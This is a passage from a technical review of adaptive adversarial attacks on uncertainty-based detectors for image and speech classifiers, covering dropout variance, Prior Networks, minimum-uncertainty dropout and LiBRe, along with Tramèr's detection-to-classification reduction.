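Drawing new random samples matters when a fixed set is too small to represent the rest. One of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. They wrote that searching over many more patterns would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. Their own targeted attack, which used expectation over transformation, succeeded on every image within an L-infinity limit of 0.031, even when success required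 the classifier to be wrong in all ten runs.

Stochastic activation pruning is the closest of the nine defenses to dropout. It randomly switches off units in each layer, with probabilities that depend on how active they are. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random runs at each step, which reduced accuracy to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031. When they counted an attack as successful only if all ten test runs gave a wrong label, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%. This stricter test is closer to what a dropout detector measures, although the ten runs can all be wrong and still predict different classes.

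Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that defenders were still handling randomness badly when they tested their defences. One defence blended each input with random other images and averaged the results. Its designers ran a standard attack several times and averaged the resulting changes to the image, which left accuracy at about 57%. This averaging does not help much, because each run has already followed an unreliable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over the random blends at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence. Another defence deleted random pixels and reconstructed the image. Averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions lowered its accuracy from 35% to 15%.

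### The average loss and the loss of the average

An attacker using expectation over transformation can average the predictions across runs and compute the cross-entropy loss of that average, or compute the loss for each run and average the losses. The two results differ because cross-entropy takes a logarithm, and in an untargeted attack the difference can determine whether the search succeeds.

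Suppose two dropout passes in a two-class problem assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 to the true class. Using natural logarithms, the losses are 0.11 and 9.21, which average 4.66. The average probability is 0.45, and its loss is only 0.80. If both passes instead assign the true class a probability of 0.1, the result is 2.30 whether the losses or the probabilities are averaged.

| True-class probability in the two passes | Average loss | Loss of the average | Dropout variance | Mutual information |
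|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.0001 | 4.66 | 0.80 | 0.405 | 0.76 bits |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who maximises the average loss prefers the first case, even though it is worse for both fooling the classifier and evading the detector. The average prediction is barely wrong, and with more than two classes the true class might still have the highest probability. The passes also disagree, and their dropout variance is about 20 times the 0.02 threshold that Carlini and Wagner used. Maximising the loss of the average prediction leads to the second case, in which both passes are wrong and agree.

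The gradients explain the preference. Suppose the attacker can slightly raise the wrong class's logit, relative to the true class's, in one of the two passes. If that pass gives the true class probability $p$, the average loss rises in proportion to $1 - p$. The same change therefore raises the average loss ten times as much in the pass at 0.0001, which already misclassifies the input, as in the pass at 0.9. The loss of the average rises in proportion to $p(1 - p)$, so the change raises it about 900 times as much in the pass at 0.9 as in the other. Rawat and colleagues' one-step attack on Bayesian networks used this second weighting.

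A targeted attack can safely minimize the average loss for the target class across passes. Making this average small also makes the loss of the averaged prediction small, because the average loss is never the smaller of the two. A single pass that gives the target a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.21 to the total, and the other passes cannot cancel this because no loss falls below zero. A large average loss, however, does not guarantee a large loss for the averaged prediction.

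With more than two classes, an untargeted attack on the loss of the passes' average prediction can still leave the passes predicting different wrong classes, as in Rawat and colleagues' attack. An attacker who must also evade a detector that measures disagreement does better to target one wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues often attacked each wrong class in turn and kept the best result, because a good targeted loss is sometimes easier to write than a good untargeted one.

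Tramèr and his co-authors attacked a defence that took a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision. Its designers had reported 13.5% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 0.1. An attack using the loss of the networks' averaged prediction reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a limit of 0.031, less than a third as large. Tramèr and his co-authors noted that this loss does not exactly match a majority vote, since two networks are enough to win, but they tried it first because it was simple.

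### Why a weighted sum can fail

The obvious way to fool a classifier and a detector together is to add their losses. If $L(x', t)$ is the classification loss for target class $t$ and $g(x')$ is the detector's score, the attacker minimises

$$L(x', t) + \lambda\, g(x')$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the detector counts. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, described the typical failure as perturbation waste. The search spends its limited distortion on pushing the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right label, or the reverse. A value of $\lambda$ that avoids this at the end of the search may be wrong at the beginning, and in the worst case no single value works throughout.

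The range of $\lambda$ that works against both the classifier and the detector can be narrow. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the classification loss falls fastest along $(1, 0)$ and the detector's score falls fastest along $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The weighted sum moves the input along $(1 - 0.8\lambda,\ 0.6\lambda)$, which lowers the classification loss only if $\lambda$ is below 1.25 and the detector's score only if $\lambda$ is above 0.8. If the detector's gradient later becomes ten times as long, the useful range shifts to between 0.08 and 0.125, so every value that worked before now raises the classification loss.

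Uncertainty scores also make the attack harder because a natural image usually starts with the right label and low uncertainty, and the attack has to pass through a region where the model is unsure to reach a confident wrong label. Suppose a two-class problem uses predictive entropy in bits as the score, with a weight $\lambda$ of 3, and the target class starts with a probability of 0.01. Gradient descent raises that probability to about 0.11 and stops, because raising it further would increase the weighted entropy more than it reduced the classification loss. The total loss there is about 3.7. It would be 0.25 at a target probability of 0.99, but gradient descent cannot get there without first increasing the loss. A $\lambda$ of 2 would avoid this problem in the example, but the range of values that work depends on the network, the image and the score.

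Adding more terms to a joint loss makes the problem worse. Hu and colleagues built a detector that flags an image if random noise changes its prediction too much, or if a standard attack needs too many steps to change its label. The first test catches images near the decision boundary, and the second catches images too far from it. Hu and colleagues had attacked the detector with a sum of four losses, only one of which had its own weight. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confident adversarial example without a joint loss, then used binary search along the straight line back to the original image to find a point that passed both tests. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the detector flagged none of the examples.

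### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and his co-authors proposed two attacks that do not need $\lambda$. In one, selective gradient descent, the attacker checks at each step whether the classifier predicts the target class. If it does not, the step lowers only the classification loss, and if it does, the step lowers only the detector's score. This avoids using distortion on a condition that the image already meets.

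Its weakness is that the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each kind of step undoes the other. The orthogonal version removes the conflict before taking the step. Let $u$ be the direction that helps against the classifier and $v$ the direction that helps against the detector. When it is the classifier's turn, the attacker subtracts from $u$ the part that lies along $v$:

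$$u_\perp = u - \frac{u \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

With $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (-0.8, 0.6)$, the dot product $u \cdot v$ is $-0.8$ and $v \cdot v$ is 1. The projected step is

$$(1, 0) + 0.8 \times (-0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48)$$

This step's dot product with $v$ is $-0.288 + 0.288 = 0$, so it leaves the detector's score unchanged to first order, apart from effects that become negligible as the step shrinks. It still makes progress of 0.36 against the classifier. The full step $(1, 0)$ would make progress of 1 against the classifier but lose 0.8 against the detector. On steps that target the detector, the attacker swaps the roles of $u$ and $v$.

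Bryniarski and colleagues print the formula with its subscripts reversed from the usual notation. Read in the usual way, it would give $(1.8, 0)$ here, a longer step in the direction that harms the attack on the detector. Their text describes the orthogonal step correctly. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which trains detectors on adversarial examples to make them more robust, repeats the formula with the same reversed subscripts.

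Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence plants patterns in the network during training that attract attacks, then looks for traces of those patterns.
- Dense-layer analysis trains a second network on the activations of the classifier's inner layers.
- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier's prediction with that of a second network that sees a transformed version of the image.
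- The steganalysis detector looks for disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels, a method borrowed from the search for hidden messages in images.

The first three ran on CIFAR-10 and the last on ImageNet. Every attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives the share of attacks that produced the target label and escaped detection at an L-infinity limit of 0.01, with the detector's threshold set to flag 5% or 50% of natural images.

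| Detector | Success in the original tests | Selective, 5% flagged | Orthogonal, 5% flagged | Selective, 50% flagged | Orthogonal, 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Dense-layer analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | Not run | 98.8% | Not run | 54% |

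At a limit of 0.031, every attack succeeded at least 99.6% of the time against a detector that flagged 5% of natural images. For the steganalysis detector, they replaced the original ensemble of simple classifiers with a small neural network that used the same features, so that result applies more to the features than to the published system. Neither kind of step was always better, but against dense-layer analysis the selective one succeeded more than twice as often as the other.

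None of the four scores measures a model's uncertainty, and the orthogonal version can fail completely on one that does. In a two-class problem, predictive entropy and the loss of the average prediction both depend only on the average probability of the target class. Their gradients lie along the same line, so nothing remains once the attacker removes the shared part. The selective version still works because it ignores the entropy until the label changes, after which lowering the entropy raises the target's probability further. With more classes, or with mutual information as the score, the two gradients need not lie along the same line. Bryniarski and colleagues discouraged others from applying their attack blindly. Feng and colleagues later divided the problem differently in PGD+, a two-stage attack on Bayesian networks.

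### Copying a natural image's scores

A detector can also treat abnormally low uncertainty as suspicious, which defeats an attacker who simply makes the model as certain as possible. Roth and colleagues published a detector in 2019 that effectively checks for both high and low uncertainty. It adds random noise to an image many times and measures how far the gaps between the logits shift. Tramèr and colleagues split its score into two parts. The first is large if noise often changes the prediction, so it detects attacks that minimise distortion, which stop near the decision boundary. The second is large if the model is unusually confident without noise, so it detects projected gradient descent, which pushes confidence as high as it can.

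Roth and his co-authors had tried expectation over transformation, averaging over the noise while maximising the usual classification loss. This made the examples resistant to noise but left their confidence abnormally high, so the attack seldom succeeded. Tramèr and his co-authors changed the goal. They picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an altered image $x'$ with the same logits:

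$$\text{minimise} \quad \|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the attack with the new loss always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. Roth and colleagues had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at that limit. When the attack also averaged the new loss over the noise, the detector caught none. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that averaging over a defence's randomness is not enough if the attacker averages the wrong objective.

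The same approach should work against a detector that sets both an upper and a lower limit on uncertainty. If an altered image produces the same logits as a natural image in every dropout pass, any score computed from those logits will be the same for both images. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this on dropout, and they expected logits to be much harder to match on an adversarially trained network.

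### How much the better attacks broke

Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and substantially reduced the claimed performance of all of them. Nearly all the designers had already tested their defences against adaptive attacks, so the earlier criticism that researchers tested only against attackers unaware of the defence no longer applied. These attacks were too weak, often because a higher loss did not reliably mean a more successful attack.

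The strongest defence, by Yin and colleagues, retained some accuracy under attack. It used a set of adversarially trained detectors, one for each class. If the classifier labels an image as a dog, the dog detector must also accept it. Yin and colleagues' own attack raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, but that detector may not be the one that must accept the image. Tramèr and his co-authors chose a target class, made the classifier predict it, and then raised only that class's detector score. At a false positive rate of 5%, this reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. The accuracy of a second version of the defence, which used the detectors themselves as the classifier, fell from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and his co-authors doubted that further work would lower these figures much, because doubling the number of steps and adding restarts changed them by only one percentage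 point.

They also did not offer their attacks as a standard test. They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, so each defence needs an attack designed around it. This makes new detection papers hard to judge, since a failed attack may mean that the detector is strong or that the attacker made a mistake.

### A robust detector yields a robust classifier

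Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ yields a classifier robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. Researchers know a good deal about how robust classifiers can currently be made, so they can judge a detection claim by the classifier robustness it implies, without attacking the detector.

Here a detector $D$ is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an input $x$ with true label $y$ if it meets two conditions:

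- it accepts $x$ itself and labels it $y$;
- for every altered input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, it either rejects the input or labels it $y$.

The first condition rules out a detector that detects every adversarial example by rejecting every input. The distance can be any metric, such as L2 or L-infinity.

Given an input $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have altered, the new classifier $C$ first runs $D$. If $D$ accepts $\hat{x}$, then $C$ outputs $D$'s label. If $D$ rejects $\hat{x}$, then $C$ searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that $D$ accepts, and outputs $D$'s label for that input. If there is none, $C$ guesses.

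To prove that this works, suppose that $D$ is robust on $x$ and that the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. If $D$ accepts $\hat{x}$, the label must be $y$, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $D$ rejects $\hat{x}$, the search cannot come back empty, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $D$ accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

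$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

Since $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and $D$ accepts it, $D$ must label it $y$. In every case $C$ outputs the right label. $C$ is therefore robust at $\epsilon/2$ on every input where $D$ is robust at $\epsilon$, and its accuracy on natural inputs is at least as high as $D$'s.

The same relationship holds for error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message. Tramèr's proof does not depend on how the detector computes its score, so it applies to detectors that use dropout variance or mutual information. It assumes a deterministic detector, but Tramèr says it extends easily to randomized ones.

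He also proved the converse. One can build a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ from a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled input within $\epsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by $\epsilon$ and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. The point halfway between the two inputs must have the same wrong label, since otherwise the detector would have rejected the result. That point is only $\epsilon/2$ from $x$, so the classifier was not robust at $x$. Tramèr states this for any metric, although the argument works only if a halfway point exists, as it does for L2 and L-infinity. A drawback of the new detector is that it also rejects natural inputs close to a decision boundary.

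### What the cost of the search leaves open

The classifier $C$ is explicit but impractical. To label a rejected input, it has to search a space of thousands of dimensions for an accepted one, and for a neural network no efficient method is guaranteed to find one. The theorem therefore leaves open the possibility of a good detector. It shows that such a detector would imply a robust classifier that takes too much computation to run. The existence of that classifier would not be surprising, since human vision already suggests that robust classification is possible.

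Tramèr's case for suspicion also depends on the premise that unlimited computing time would not make robust classification much easier. He cites a proof that, for one artificial task, a more robust classifier requires more training data no matter how much computation is available. He also notes that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images and fails only on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. The reduction uses no extra data, because it takes a trained detector as it is and adds computation only when classifying. Tramèr says he does not know whether the premise is true. If a slow search at test time could make classifiers much more robust, a strong detector would be less surprising.

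With that caveat, he compared the claims of 14 published detectors with the best robust classifiers available at half the distance. Most of the papers did not report robust accuracy, so he started from 100% and subtracted the classifier's ordinary error rate, the share of natural images that the detector flagged and the share of adversarial examples that it missed. This counts some inputs twice and so understates the claimed robust accuracy. For example, for a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021, these rates were 5%, 20% and 19% on CIFAR-10, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The table shows this and four other cases.

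| Detector | Dataset and distance | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST, L2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 1.7 | At least 90% | 66% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

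For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier more robust than any then known, though none of the papers had reported such an advance. Feinman and colleagues' combination of dropout variance and density is one of the 12, by only seven points. They had tested it only against fixed attacks and had not measured the worst case, but Tramèr treats such results as an estimate of it. The comparison also depends on the classifiers of 2021, so a claim that looked implausible then could become plausible as classifiers improve.

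Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr gives this match less weight as evidence for the reduction because extra computation clearly helps with certification, since a defender with unlimited time could check every point around an input.

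A detector can pass Tramèr's comparison and still not be robust. Roth and colleagues claimed 66%, well below the 79% that the best classifier achieved at half the distance, so the comparison gave no reason to doubt their claim. But Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated that detector by copying the logits of natural images.

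## 2018 to 2021: later uncertainty detectors and how they were tested

While attackers were learning to fool a classifier and its detector together, other researchers kept building detectors that use uncertainty. For four of these detectors, the designers also ran their own adaptive attacks. The attackers in these tests knew a great deal about the detector, but some used that knowledge much more fully than others.

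### Training a network to output its uncertainty

The designer of a dropout detector cannot choose which inputs the sampled networks will disagree on. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, instead trained a single network to output its uncertainty directly. For each class $c$, the network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $c$ is

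$$p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_c \alpha_c$$

and the total $\alpha_0$ sets how tightly the distribution concentrates around that prediction.

In a two-class problem, outputs of (50, 50) and (1, 1) both predict 0.5 for each class. With (50, 50), almost all the distribution lies near an even split, which represents high confidence that the input is ambiguous, so the mutual information is only 0.007 bits. With (1, 1), every split is equally likely, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. The detector computes this score from one forward pass, without sampling.

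Malinin and Gales trained the network to output a concentrated Dirichlet distribution for images it should classify and a flat one, with every $\alpha_c$ equal to 1, for images it should reject. They trained one version to classify CIFAR-10 and reject CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs from other classes. They trained a second version to also reject images altered by the fast gradient sign method, and made these images during training with changes of random size. Both versions misclassified about 8% of natural test images, as did an ordinary network used for comparison.

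They measured what they called the joint success rate, the share of attacks that both change the prediction and pass the detector. For each attack, they set the detector's threshold so that this rate equalled the false positive rate, the share of natural images rejected. At a joint success rate of 15%, the detector therefore also rejects 15% of natural images, far more than most defenders would accept.

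Against attackers unaware of the detector, mutual information from dropout caught one-step examples but failed on ten-step iterative attacks, which reached a joint success rate above 90% at small distortions. At the threshold that gives this rate, the detector also rejects over 90% of natural images, so the altered images were generally less uncertain than natural ones. The first Prior Network did somewhat better, with the joint success rate peaking at 80%. The version trained on one-step examples blocked one-step attacks completely and held iterative attacks to a peak of 15%.

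### Swapping two classes in the prediction

Malinin and Gales simulated an attacker who knows the detector by searching for an image that changes the predicted class without changing the uncertainty. Suppose that for a natural image the network outputs 90 for dog, 5 for cat and 1 for each of eight other classes. The attacker searches for an image that produces the same list with the dog and cat numbers swapped. Mutual information does not depend on which class has which number, so an image that produced the swapped list exactly would have the same mutual information as the natural image.

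The attack minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, from the swapped Dirichlet to the network's output. It used the momentum iterative method with up to 100 steps and an L-infinity limit of 40, presumably on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The target was always the second most likely class.

The attack reached the target class 45% of the time on the first Prior Network and 40% on the second, while the equivalent attack on an ordinary network succeeded almost every time. The area under the ROC curve fell by only about ten percentage points. Examples transferred from other networks failed against every model.

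This attack did aim at the detector's score, since matching the Dirichlet fixes the mutual information. But evasion requires only the target class and a score below the threshold, and this loss also penalised any mismatch in the other eight numbers. The perturbation limit of 40/255 is five times the 8/255 common in later work on CIFAR-10. When an attack with such a large limit fails more than half the time, the search may be missing adversarial examples that exist. Malinin and Gales reported no attempts with other target classes or a different loss.

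The attack on their dropout baseline was less direct. It swapped the probabilities of two classes in the predicted distribution, which kept predictive entropy the same, but the detector scored mutual information. Smith and Gal had pointed out that low predictive entropy limits how high mutual information can be. However, the attack's loss did not reward agreement between dropout passes, which would have lowered mutual information further. This mismatch may partly explain why dropout resisted attack better than the ordinary network.

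Malinin and Gales concluded that, with appropriate measures of uncertainty, adversarial attacks "are not a great security concern". They also asked for tests against stronger attacks designed to evade detection.

### Choosing which units to drop

Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, kept dropout but changed how it selects units. Ordinary dropout switches off every unit with the same probability. Their detector chooses separate probabilities for each image to make the uncertainty as low as possible, and flags the image if the uncertainty is still high. They expected this to lower the uncertainty more on natural images than on adversarial ones, which would reduce false alarms.

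In each layer, the method makes $C$ random draws with replacement and keeps every unit it draws at least once. If each draw picks unit $i$ with probability $p_i$, the unit survives with probability $\pi_i = 1 - (1 - p_i)^C$. The method divides the activation $x_i$ of a surviving unit by $\pi_i$, so its average value stays the same. The variance that a layer passes on is then at most proportional to

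$$\sum_i x_i^2 \left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right)$$

and the detector picks the probabilities $p_i$ that minimise this sum.

For a layer with activations of 3 and 1, two draws with equal probabilities give each unit a 75% chance of surviving, and the sum is 3.33. Making the probabilities proportional to the activations (0.75 and 0.25) reduces the sum to 1.89, because the larger activation then survives 94% of the time. Sheikholeslami and her co-authors showed that this proportional rule is close to the best choice when $C$ is small. Stochastic activation pruning also uses this rule. Athalye and colleagues had reduced that defence to zero accuracy, but they attacked it as a classifier, not as a detector.

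The detector needs no retraining and scores each input by mutual information over 20 forward passes. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The perturbation limit for the first three attacks was 20/255.

| Attack | Uniform dropout | Activation pruning | Minimum uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 81.0 | 85.3 | 88.7 |
| Momentum iterative | 76.5 | 79.1 | 81.0 |
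| Basic iterative | 68.0 | 69.3 | 65.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 78.8 | 79.7 | 81.6 |
| All attacks together | 71.7 | 74.2 | 76.0 |

The new method beat uniform dropout by about four points on the mixture of attacks but did worse than uniform dropout on the basic iterative attack. These figures also favour the defender because, except in the bottom row, the settings for each attack came from validation on that attack. Sheikholeslami and colleagues reported ROC curves but no detection rate at a chosen false positive rate.

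Their version of Carlini and Wagner's attack was weak. It ran for at most 20 steps per round, compared with up to 10,000 in the original. On photographs of cats and dogs, the classifier still labelled 69% of the altered images correctly, though an attack that can keep increasing the distortion should fool it almost every time.

### One step against two objectives

Sheikholeslami and colleagues ran their adaptive test on the cats and dogs images, adding the variance of the outputs to the attacker's loss with a weight $\mu$ of 0.01, 0.1 or 1. They averaged the gradient over 50 random passes and took a single step of size 10 or 20. Raising $\mu$ made the attack succeed less often against every dropout scheme they tested. It also slightly lowered the area under the curve for the minimum-uncertainty detector and slightly raised it for uniform dropout. They took the lower success rate as a sign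 of robustness.

The loss was close to the detector's score, because variance is the leading term of mutual information. The larger problem is that the attack took only one step. Even without the variance term, the one-step attack with $\epsilon = 10$ reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 94.5% to about 75%, while the momentum attack reduced it to 13%. The adaptive test therefore added a second objective to an attack that already failed on most images.

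The classification term also used the network with dropout off, and only the variance term used the random passes. On a natural image the passes mostly agree on the correct class, so the easiest way to lower the variance is to make them agree on it more firmly. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 loss over many dropout networks had pushed the passes towards a shared wrong answer, but this loss did not. One would expect the conflict between the two terms to make the success rate fall, whether or not the detector is robust.

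Sheikholeslami and colleagues acknowledged as a complication that the dropout probabilities depend on the image, so they change as the attacker changes it. An iterative attack could recompute the probabilities at every step, but the researchers did not try one.

### Disagreement between transcriptions

Speech recognition needs a different measure of disagreement, because the output is a string of characters whose length can vary between passes. In *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin (2020) ran Mozilla's DeepSpeech system 50 times on each recording with dropout on. They compared the transcriptions by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. They used the transcription with the lowest average distance to the rest as the centre. If three passes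 give "cat", "cat" and "cart", the centre is "cat" and the distances from it are 0, 0 and 1.

Their best detector summarised the 50 distances by the first four moments of their distribution and fed these to a linear classifier. They trained and tested it on 500 recordings of about five seconds each and an adversarial version of every one. The attacker always wanted the system to transcribe "okay google unlock phone and delete files". Against Carlini and Wagner's audio attack, which does not account for dropout, the detector was 96.5% accurate.

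The adaptive attacker optimised for the target phrase with dropout off and on at once:

$$\text{minimise} \quad \ell(x + \delta, t) + \ell_{p}(x + \delta, t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the added sound, $t$ is the target phrase, $\ell$ is the transcription loss, and $\ell_p$ is the same loss with dropout at rate $p$. A further constraint kept the added sound quieter than the recording by a set margin. This attack lowered the detector's accuracy to 88.5%. With equal numbers of natural and adversarial recordings, this means the miss rate and the false positive rate average 11.5%. Jayashankar and colleagues did not report the two rates separately or how loud the added sound had to be.

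The loss has no term for edit distance, but none is needed because the distances are all zero if every pass produces the target phrase. The attack's weakness is that the attacker optimised the recording at a dropout rate of 0.05, the rate used to train DeepSpeech, while the detector used 0.1, which adds more randomness.

Jayashankar and colleagues chose these rates because attacks optimised at rates above 0.05 seldom produced the target phrase, and at 0.1 they almost never did. The task could be truly difficult, since the passes have to agree on a whole sentence instead of one label, but noisy gradients could also explain the failures. The paper did not report averaging the loss over several passes at each step, which was by then the standard way to attack a randomised defence. A recording optimised this way at 0.1, over many passes, would have been a much better test of the detector.

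### LiBRe and disagreement inside the network

In *LiBRe*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021) aimed to build a Bayesian detector that needed little enough computation for large image classifiers. Their method, Lightweight Bayesian Refinement, starts from a trained network and makes 20 copies of the last block of layers before the output layer. The copies share the earlier layers, so most of the computation happens only once. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned the copies for six passes through the data, assigning each training image to a random copy so that the copies would become more different from each other.

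They fine-tuned the copies to disagree about noisy images, rather than relying on them to disagree about adversarial images on their own. They added uniform random noise to training images, ran each noisy image through two copies, and rewarded a large distance between the resulting features, up to a cap. The noise ranged from half to twice the distortion limit of the attacks they later tested, so the defender had a good idea of how strong those attacks would be.

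The score is the variance of the features that the copies pass to the output layer. If copy $t$ produces features $z_t$ and their average over $T$ copies is $\bar{z}$, then

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T - 1}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|z_t\|^2 - T\,\|\bar{z}\|^2\right)$$

This score can be high even when the copies make identical predictions. Suppose the output layer adds two features to get a class's logit. Copies with features (4, 0) and (0, 4) then give the same logit of 4 and the same probabilities, so the variance of the predictions is zero, but the feature variance is 16.

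Against attackers who did not target the uncertainty score, detection depended heavily on which score was used. Deng and colleagues attacked the average prediction of 20 samples, using knowledge of the classifier and its randomness, but the attack's objective had no term for uncertainty. Feature variance gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.994 against projected gradient descent, while the variance of the softmax outputs gave 0.361 on the same network. They suggested that the softmax discards information that detection needs. Another possible explanation is that an attack on the prediction pushes all the samples towards the same confident answer, which lowers softmax variance but still lets the hidden features differ.

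In the paper's supplement, Deng and colleagues added a term for minimising uncertainty to each of their ten attacks. The table compares the areas under the ROC curve on ImageNet before and after this change. The dropout column also uses feature variance.

| Attack | Dropout, ordinary attack | LiBRe, ordinary attack | LiBRe, uncertainty in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.607 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
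| Fast gradient sign, L2 | 0.577 | 0.995 | 0.963 |
| Iterative, randomly transformed inputs | 0.628 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Basic iterative | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.237 |
| Basic iterative, L2 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.254 |
| Projected gradient descent | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.221 |
| Projected gradient descent, L2 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.221 |
| Momentum iterative | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.163 |
| Iterative, smoothed gradients | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.199 |
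| Carlini and Wagner's loss | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.036 |

The detector performed well below chance against seven of the ten attacks. With Carlini and Wagner's loss, a random adversarial image received a lower uncertainty score than a random natural one 96% of the time. The detector still worked against the two one-step attacks and the attack that randomly transforms its input, but an attacker can choose any of the other seven. Those three are also the only attacks on which LiBRe had clearly beaten dropout.

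Carlini and Wagner had failed against dropout variance when they put the score itself into the loss, but the same approach worked here. Deng and colleagues may have made the score easier to attack directly by computing it from the features instead of the predictions. Unlike softmax variance, feature variance does not flatten out when a pass is confident, and its gradient with respect to the features grows with the disagreement between passes.

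Even for this test, the supplement does not give the weight of the uncertainty term, the number of copies the attacker averaged over, or how many of the low-uncertainty images still fooled the classifier. These figures count a low-uncertainty image against the detector even if the classifier still labels it correctly, in which case the attack has failed. The supplement sets a limit of 16/255 for all experiments, so the attacks apparently needed no extra distortion.

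### Comparisons that favour one side

The supplement also describes a shortcut in the face-recognition tests, where the attacker alters one of two photos of the same person to push the two photos' features apart. The attack on LiBRe used features averaged over the copies. Doing the same for dropout would have taken too much GPU memory, so Deng and colleagues attacked that network with dropout off, then measured its uncertainty over 20 passes with dropout on.

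The attacker in the dropout test therefore knew about neither the randomness nor the detector. Dropout scored 1.000 against most of the iterative attacks, but those attacks were not designed to make the passes agree, so the scores probably overstate how well it detects attacks. The shortcut favoured dropout, so it does not explain LiBRe's advantage on one-step attacks. Deng and colleagues mention the shortcut only for face recognition, so it does not appear to affect the ImageNet table.

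LiBRe is trained to assign high uncertainty to noisy images, so it might often flag harmless pictures from a camera that produces grainy images. None of these figures measure that risk, because Deng and his co-authors compared adversarial images with clean images only. They gave no false positive rate, even for clean images. Feinman and colleagues, and later Smith and Gal, had required their detectors to accept images with harmless noise.

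Deng and colleagues conceded that LiBRe would probably fail against attackers who know everything about it, but had no doubt that it is effective when attackers don't know how it works. To support the second claim, they showed that LiBRe almost perfectly detected adversarial examples made on an ordinary network, a ResNet-152. They did not report a limited-knowledge attack like the one Carlini and Wagner had used on dropout. They expected adversarial training to help, but left it to future work.

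BATER, another detector from 2021, also uses a Bayesian network and compares its hidden-layer outputs. An attacker would have to control those outputs as well as the prediction, as the joint attack on LiBRe tried to do. Outside researchers do not appear to have published adaptive attacks on BATER, LiBRe, the speech detector or minimum-uncertainty dropout. The main evidence on how the last three perform against an informed attacker still comes from their designers.

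## 2021 to 2024: attacks on the uncertainty estimate itself

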